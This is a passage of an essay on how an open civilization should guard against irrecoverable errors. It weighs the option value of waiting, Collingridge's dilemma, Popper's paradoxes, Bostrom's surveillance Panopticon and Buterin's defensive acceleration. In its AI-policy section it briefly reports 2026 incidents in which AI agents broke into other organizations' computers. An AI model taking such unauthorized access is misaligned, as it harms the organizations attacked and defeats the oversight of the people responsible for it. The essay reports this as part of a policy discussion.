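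Their mathematics is sound, as the effect of a constant hazard shows. But it does not establish which activities carry a risk of ruin, and defenders of modified crops deny that the crops do. Holding back also carries a risk of ruin, so a civilization has to compare that risk with the total risk of going ahead.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why people who may learn more later should be reluctant to do something irreversible now. A developer who leaves a wild valley alone can still build there next year, but she can't restore the valley once she has built on it. If she might learn by next year how valuable the valley is, keeping the choice open is worth something, even if she is not especially afraid of risk.

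Suppose that using a new technology would bring people a benefit of 10, but with a 20 percent chance of also causing an irreversible loss of 40. Using it now has an expected value of 10 − 0.2 × 40, or 2, so this seems better than never using it. But suppose they could find out whether it was dangerous by waiting, and that the delay would reduce the expected value by 2. They would then use the technology only if it was safe, so waiting would have an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 2, or 6. If they waited and learned nothing, they would face the original gamble, and waiting would be worth 2 − 2, or 0.

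Whether waiting is better therefore depends on whether people learn anything by waiting. If waiting uncovers a real danger only some of the time and never raises a false alarm, its value is 6 times the chance of uncovering the danger, so it is better than acting at once only if that chance is greater than one in three.

Wildavsky's objection is strongest here. He thought that people learn about a technology mainly by using it, so a delay in which nobody tries anything may teach them very little. But they could also start with a small trial, using the technology at a tenth of its full scale and expanding it only if it is safe. The table assumes that the delay from this trial causes a loss of 2, the same as waiting.

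| Choice | Result if safe (80%) | Result if dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 8 | −32 | 0 |
| Small trial that can do a tenth of the harm | 8 | −5 | 5.4 |
| Small trial that can do all the harm | 8 | −41 | −1.8 |

A small trial is nearly as good as waiting for the truth if it can do only a little harm, as when doctors give a drug to fifty volunteers. But a small trial of a germ that can spread around the world from one laboratory is worse than never using the technology at all, which is worth 0. Short quotes Wildavsky's advice to "sample the unknown in small doses", which can't be followed when even a small trial could do great harm.

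Other changes to the example favor going ahead. If people could repair enough of the damage to cut the loss from 40 to 15, acting now would be worth 7 and waiting would still be worth 6. Waiting is also worth less if it leaves people in danger. If the delay carried a 10 percent chance of a different loss of 40 that the technology would have prevented, waiting would be worth only 2, the same as acting now in the original example. Deutsch thinks civilization is often in this position. He may be right about vaccines and asteroid defenses, but most inventions do not protect anyone from a catastrophe.

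In *The Bright Side*, Deutsch himself illustrates the value of waiting by retelling the story of a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. A lot can happen in a year, the prisoner explains. The king might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch admires him for being open to solutions that nobody can yet imagine. But the prisoner can hope to benefit from those solutions only because he has postponed his execution.

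### Keeping technologies correctable

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a difficulty with both waiting to use a technology and trying it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Cities built around the car, for example, cannot quickly do without it.

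Like Popper, Collingridge assumed that people will make mistakes however hard they try to predict the future. So he advised them to prefer technologies that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. Wildavsky's trial and error needs this condition, because two technologies may both permit trials and still differ greatly in how fast people can learn from them.

Suppose a country orders one power station at the start of every year, and a fault in the design appears after a station has run for two years. If each station takes two years to build, the country will discover the fault after ordering four. If each takes ten years, it will have ordered twelve. The slower program is also harder to abandon, because the country has spent more money and trained more people for it. A government that followed Collingridge's advice might choose smaller, faster-built stations even if their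 electricity cost slightly more.

His advice is most useful for harms that grow as a technology spreads. It offers less protection when the first use could be fatal, because people cannot correct a fatal mistake, however flexible their arrangements are.

### Resilience in AI policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar ideas to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new methods. They do not think anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. So they favor measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better cyberdefenses, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

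They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies. They argue that such restrictions would be hard to enforce, and that if everyone came to depend on a few models, a flaw in one could do damage everywhere. Wildavsky made much the same argument for using several sources of energy.

Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people are already adopting AI quickly and that AIs may come to far exceed human abilities. If this is right, institutions may not have decades to adapt. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers give some support to each side. People discovered the break-ins and changed their safeguards, as a policy of resilience requires, but the agents had become capable of serious harm within a year or so of the exchange.

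The value of variety also depends on the danger. Having many different AI systems protects people against a flaw in one of them, but not if any one system could help a terrorist make a germ that kills billions. In that case, more systems would give the terrorist more chances to find one with poor safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders should concentrate on the later steps, such as obtaining the germ's ingredients. That seems sensible, but it still means preventing a particular disaster that someone has foreseen.

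### When nothing is left to recover

Resilience requires survivors who have something to rebuild with. Wildavsky acknowledged this a decade before his book, when he and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". They were describing how a society might see its situation after losing confidence in itself, and Wildavsky's later work suggests that he thought such fears were usually exaggerated. But if the fears are correct, his reasoning favors anticipation.

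A society may not notice that it is approaching this limit. Short worried that centuries of damage might be bringing the natural world near a threshold beyond which it could not recover. People who had recovered from every earlier harm might take this as evidence that they could recover from the next one.

How much resilience can help depends on the disaster's outcome. If Rodriguez is right that survivors of a collapse would probably rebuild, then stored seeds, tools and books could be among the best protections against a permanent collapse. Isolated refuges might keep some people alive through a pandemic. Neither supplies nor refuges would help if a physics experiment destroyed the planet. Under a permanent tyranny, people might remain numerous and rich, but the government could use their wealth to strengthen its control. Political variety among countries would help more than wealth, because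 a tyranny in one country is less likely to be permanent if others remain free.

People cannot recover from irrecoverable errors, so they have to anticipate them, but anticipation is also weakest for these errors. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky noted that people can anticipate a risk only from experience or from theory, and that if experience is unsafe, "only theory is left". He added that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have. Nobody could pay to prevent every disaster that a theorist can describe, so people who accept special precautions against irrecoverable errors still have to decide which ones are plausible enough to guard against.

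## How many fixed safeguards an open civilization needs

After choosing which dangers to guard against, people must decide how firmly to fix the safeguards. A fixed safeguard is exempt from ordinary trial and error, so an open-ended civilization needs a good reason for each one. It could reasonably allow none, one, a short list, or a general capacity to stop dangers that nobody has identified yet.

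### Four answers

The case for no fixed safeguards is that a rule reflects only what its writers knew at the time. Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, gives an example in *d/acc* (2025). In 2024 California considered a bill requiring safety tests for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterward, a company trained a leading model for about $6 million, which a permanent law with that threshold would have missed. If Deutsch is right that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, a rule that slows research also delays remedies for dangers that no rule covers.

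Deutsch himself accepts one rule, never to destroy the means of correcting mistakes. The rule isn't tied to any technology, so no invention can make it obsolete. People who follow it can fix anything else they get wrong, including their other safeguards.

A short list might forbid mirror bacteria, biological weapons and a few other things. Such bans are narrow, so they leave most research and all of private life alone, and inspectors know what to look for. If Ord's estimates are roughly right, a few bans could also cover much of the danger, and a mistaken one would block only one line of research.

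The argument for a general capacity is that a list may omit the danger that matters, and people may discover the gap too late. Bostrom imagines that a biology laboratory published a paper last week and a blogger is now explaining how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have hours or days to respond. A reliable system for stopping such attacks would take many years to build, so they would need to have built it before anyone knew about this particular threat.

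### What the single rule leaves undecided

Deutsch's rule rightly forbids extinction, permanent collapse and lock-in, since each would destroy the means of correcting errors. But people have to choose between acts, and they cannot tell from the rule which acts would lead to these outcomes. Sagan opposed developing ways to deflect asteroids and Deutsch wants them sooner, yet each could appeal to the rule. Supporters of worldwide surveillance, who fear that an attacker will kill everyone, could also appeal to it, as could opponents, who fear that a tyrant will take over the system.

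The rule also sets no limit on acceptable risk. Suppose a vaccine laboratory has a one in a million chance each year of releasing a germ that kills everyone, but its vaccines reduce the yearly chance of such a disaster from other causes by two in a million. A rule against ever risking the means of correction would require closing the laboratory, while a rule to make their destruction as unlikely as possible would require keeping it open.

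The rule can also conflict with itself if it protects individuals and institutions as well as whole nations. A government that closes a journal to stop it from publishing instructions for a deadly germ destroys one means of correction to protect others. To settle such cases, people need to know which means of correction matter most.

Somebody also has to apply the rule. If every laboratory judges for itself, the least cautious one decides for everyone, but a single authority can silence its critics and claim to be protecting criticism. *Does Popper's Paradox of Tolerance defend free speech or censorship?* quotes Popper's answer, that reason depends on social institutions that protect freedom of criticism. Courts, legislatures and a free press can check one another's judgments, although they often need more time than an emergency allows.

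### Whether a fallibilist can hold a rule fixed

Somebody who thinks that any belief may be wrong seems inconsistent if he puts one rule beyond change. Popper described a similar problem in politics in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy* reproduces. If a society tolerates everyone without limit, intolerant people may destroy it, and tolerance with it. If a majority can decide anything, it can choose to be ruled by a tyrant.

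Popper thought it would be "most unwise" to suppress intolerant ideas while argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He wanted to keep the right to use force because intolerant movements might refuse to argue and teach their followers to use "their fists or pistols". Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, denies that Popper advocated censorship. Mounk is largely right about opinions, but in the same note Popper called for treating incitement to intolerance as a crime.

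Karl Popper answered the paradox of democracy by calling for a government that tolerates the tolerant and is accountable to the public. He considered majority voting the best way to control such a government, but added, "No infallible means exist."

Rijpkema (2012), in *Popper's Paradox of Democracy*, finds this unsatisfactory. If democracy simply means majority rule, a majority can abolish it, and Popper rejects this conclusion only because he dislikes it. The jurist Hans Kelsen accepted the conclusion, holding that a democracy that tries to defend itself against the will of the majority has ceased to be one.

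Rijpkema prefers an argument that the Dutch constitutional scholar George van den Bergh made in 1936. Van den Bergh defined democracy as a system of self-correction, in which people can revoke any decision. Only the decision to abolish democracy conflicts with this definition, because it removes the procedure people would need to revoke it. Rijpkema contrasts this with a decision to demolish an ancient monument. The damage may be irreversible, but voters can still change their minds and try to rebuild the monument.

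The same reasoning gives a fallibilist grounds for keeping Deutsch's rule without being certain of it. People who keep the rule can still find out if it is a mistake, but if they break it and it was right, they may never be able to restore what they destroyed. They can let anyone argue against the rule and still prevent anyone from closing the newspapers and laboratories. But this argument assumes that enforcing the rule does no irrecoverable harm.

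Germany shows how hard enforcement can be. In January 2024 its Federal Constitutional Court denied public money and tax breaks to the far-right party Die Heimat, and Germans have debated banning another party, the AfD, according to *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*. People who all want to preserve democracy can disagree about whether a particular party threatens it, and a court with the power to ban parties could ban a harmless one. Schupmann describes what the theorist Kirshner calls "the paradox of militant democracy", in which measures to defend democracy also seem to undermine it.

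The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* explains that recent theorists try to limit this danger by protecting only a small democratic core and leaving everything else open to political dispute. A small core gives officials fewer excuses to interfere, but somebody still has to decide when a party threatens it.

### Targeted measures and general protection

Bostrom distinguishes measures against particular black balls from general protection against all of them. To reduce the danger from engineered germs, for example, governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories and track important materials. They could also let a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. He suggests starting with measures like these, but warns that they cover only some of the possible dangers and might work only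 temporarily.

Targeted rules also tend to leave out some of the most dangerous people. Buterin thinks that militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and that governments will by default exempt their own militaries from any safety law they pass.

Bostrom thinks general protection requires preventive policing, which would have to catch attackers while they were still preparing. If a single attack could kill billions, every country would need such policing, including those that value privacy too highly to want it, so the world would also need strong global governance.

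He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. In the high-tech version, everyone on Earth wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI software analyzes the video and audio in real time. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can observe them. The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide people's identities unless an investigation requires them, and both software and people check that the officers do not abuse their power.

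Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person each year, the system could monitor everyone for less than 1 percent of world GDP. It might even save money by preventing ordinary crime. He thinks people might drift into such a system because each step was convenient, or demand it after an attack. He expects that if easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He considers it plausible that 8,000 or more people could not be deterred, so this policy could imprison 800,000 or more innocent people.

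Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He acknowledges saying "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of such policing and governance, partly because they are already well known, and warns against concluding that the objections are weak. He argues only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason in favor of these powers, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one commenter complains that critics often overlook this, and points out that when Bostrom called it unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for surveillance, he was discussing a germ that could kill billions after a single release.

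Even the Panopticon might miss preparations for a kind of attack that nobody had imagined, because its software has to recognize suspicious behavior. It would also do little to prevent an accident in an experiment that everyone thought was safe. The Panopticon could enforce any new prohibition very quickly, but somebody would still have to realize what to prohibit.

### When the safeguard is the error

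The main objection to general protection is that it could itself be an irrecoverable error. Bostrom himself notes that a world government would be a "single point of failure", and that if people with a sufficiently harmful ideology captured it, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* develops the objection. A government that must prevent every fatal invention also has to stay in power, because a successor might not prevent them. It therefore has a reason to crush dissent and to block harmless inventions that would make new groups powerful. Feudal rulers in Europe were secure for centuries, until merchants and industrialists grew rich and demanded influence. A world government that feared the same thing could hold technology back permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's own account.

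People who did not care about safety would also want to control such a government, since they could use its powers for any purpose. The essay adds that the government itself would have reasons to develop dangerous technology. It would need advanced AI to watch everyone, and Bostrom suggests it might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to build its own. Meanwhile, independent researchers would have trouble developing defenses.

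The essay doesn't show how likely a world government would be to commit mass murder. It cites the Khmer Rouge, which killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's population, but many governments have had great power over their citizens without doing so. The essay does give good reasons to expect strong temptations to abuse power. Abuse would be harder to end than in the past, because a world government would have no foreign rivals.

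Whether the protection is worth the risk depends on two probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a surveillance system prevents 90 percent of fatal attacks but has a 3 percent chance per century of turning into a permanent tyranny. If the chance of a fatal attack without the system is 10 percent per century, the system reduces the total risk of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If that chance is only 2 percent, the system raises the total risk to about 3.2 percent.

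Bostrom suggests that people could build such a system in advance and leave it mostly unused until they needed it. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes a warning that an architecture of surveillance "would be difficult to dismantle". If an unused system had a 0.5 percent chance each year of falling into the wrong hands, the chance over a century would be about 39 percent. Bostrom argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and so might make tyranny less likely. That is possible, but a later, less careful government could also use the tools the project had built.

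The more a safeguard covers, the worse it is if somebody corrupts it. Suppose ten authorities each enforce one ban, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of abusing its powers. On average, one of them will, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If a single authority with the same 10 percent chance enforces all ten bans, that is also the chance that it will abuse all ten powers at once.

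Some forms of international control are much less dangerous. According to the essay, agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and similar measures might restrain the most serious risks from other technologies. Bostrom also suggests starting with limited measures, so his position is closer to the essay's on the first steps than on whether people should ever go further.

### Surveillance that protects liberty

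In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen asks how people can best benefit from science and technology while making themselves safe enough. In his earlier notes on Bostrom, he suggested one possible answer, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would have to detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible.

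He is encouraged that companies such as Apple seem to do little harm with the information they collect, even though Apple has far more information about him than the East German secret police had about the typical citizen. He points out that governments usually design surveillance with little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among people with different motives. Since designers have hardly tried these protections, he thinks there may be easy ways to prevent the worst abuses.

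Bostrom calls a related idea "structured transparency". Several independent groups would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed, with names removed where possible. This would make secret abuse harder. But in a crisis, fear might lead all the groups to give permission at once.

Nielsen leaves the design to future work. The good behavior he sees in companies may depend on conditions that a worldwide system would lack. A customer can leave Apple, and Apple has to obey the courts. Nielsen points out that surveillance tends naturally toward monopoly, which makes it useful for stopping attackers everywhere. Monopoly also makes the system more dangerous if the guarantees fail. He thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept a regime like Bostrom's Panopticon, and suspects there are better ways to deal with the danger.

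### Defensive acceleration

Buterin wants to protect people without giving anyone so much power. He recommends speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack, as long as they do not put a central authority in charge. He calls this policy "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He argues that central authorities are often the source of danger, and mentions the possibility that government-funded research started the Covid pandemic, whose origin is disputed.

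He describes an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Officials detect the virus early, and people update their pocket air testers to recognize it. Most buildings already have good ventilation and filters. About 60 percent of people wear masks when a tester finds the virus and stay home if they are infected. With these measures, each case causes less than one new case on average, so the outbreak dies out within two months without compulsory measures.

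Such defenses would help against many germs, including some that nobody has listed. Misusing an air filter would also do much less harm than misusing the Panopticon. But d/acc works only where defense can become easier than attack, and Bostrom doubts that it can for nuclear weapons. Nielsen also points out that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out who will pay for defenses that protect everyone. Buterin has designed new ways to fund work that benefits the public, but he accepts that such methods need improvement.

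Speed is another problem. Buterin says the most compelling criticism came from people who expect superintelligent AI within a few years, too soon for most of the defenses he wants. His interview with Wiblin also covers a worst case, in which one group makes a sudden breakthrough and uses it to find every further improvement before anyone else. No defender would then be advanced enough to resist.

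Buterin suggests making people legally liable for harm that their AI systems cause. If that were not enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep working. The same signatures would authorize every chip in the world, so no government could quietly exempt its army. He calls both measures temporary, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now.

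His proposed pause gives a few institutions central control over an important technology, which d/acc was supposed to avoid. But it would fail less badly than the Panopticon. If the three bodies wrongly withheld their signatures, people would lose most of their AI computing until somebody fixed the problem, but they would still be free to criticize the decision and replace the officials who made it.

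### What each answer assumes

The four answers differ in how much they rely on lists, foresight and the ability to recover.

| Fixed safeguard | Lists | Foresight | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No list would stay accurate for long | People will recognize new dangers in time to find remedies | Enough people will survive early mistakes to learn from them |
| Deutsch's rule | People do not need a list to state the rule | Somebody can tell which acts would end correction | People can repair any damage that leaves correction possible |
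| A short list of bans | The worst dangers are few and already known | People can foresee the listed dangers | Unlisted dangers are survivable, or develop slowly enough to add to the list |
| A general capacity | Some of the worst dangers are not on any list | Officials can recognize a new danger once it appears | People can recover if officials abuse the capacity |

Having no fixed safeguards would be reasonable if every danger came with a warning that civilization could survive. A short list of safeguards is better for a danger like mirror bacteria, which scientists identified early and which only well-equipped laboratories could create. Neither approach would be enough if thousands of people suddenly learned how to make a germ that kills billions. A general capacity to prevent such attacks might then save civilization, but the people who built it would have to bet that nobody would use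 it to establish a permanent tyranny.

A country can combine the answers by following Deutsch's rule, banning mirror bacteria and investing in air filters. The answers conflict mainly when a safeguard against one irrecoverable error would make another more likely.

### Fixing an aim without fixing the means

People can keep an aim fixed and still change how they pursue it. Congress, for example, has changed American drug law more than once, each time to protect patients. A civilization could keep the aim of preserving its means of correcting errors, and revise its bans, inspections and defenses as it learned more. That aim would be its one fixed safeguard, and the others would be adjustable.

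This removes much of the conflict with fallibilism, because people can correct a mistaken precaution without giving up its purpose. But the purpose protects nobody unless the precautions work, and some precautions are hard to change once they exist. For example, a government with a worldwide surveillance system might use it to find everyone who wanted to change the system, even after announcing that it was open to revision.

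The opposite danger is abandoning a necessary ban too easily. If a legislature has a 2 percent chance each year of wrongly lifting a ban on a fatal technology, the chance that it will do so within 50 years is about 64 percent. If a second, independent body with the same error rate must also agree, the chance falls to about 2 percent.

The second body would also make it harder to lift an unnecessary ban. If each body had an independent 50 percent chance each year of recognizing that the ban was unnecessary, it would take an average of four years for both to do so in the same year, instead of two years for one body alone. Two extra years without a useful technology could do real harm, and if the technology were a lifesaving drug, many people could die. But if the technology could kill everyone, the delay is probably worth accepting, because people can lift the ban later but could not undo the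 disaster.

This reasoning does not justify making every safeguard hard to change. It applies to a ban on mirror bacteria, because people can end the ban whenever the responsible bodies agree, but not to the Panopticon, which could give officials the power to prevent anyone from ever ending it.
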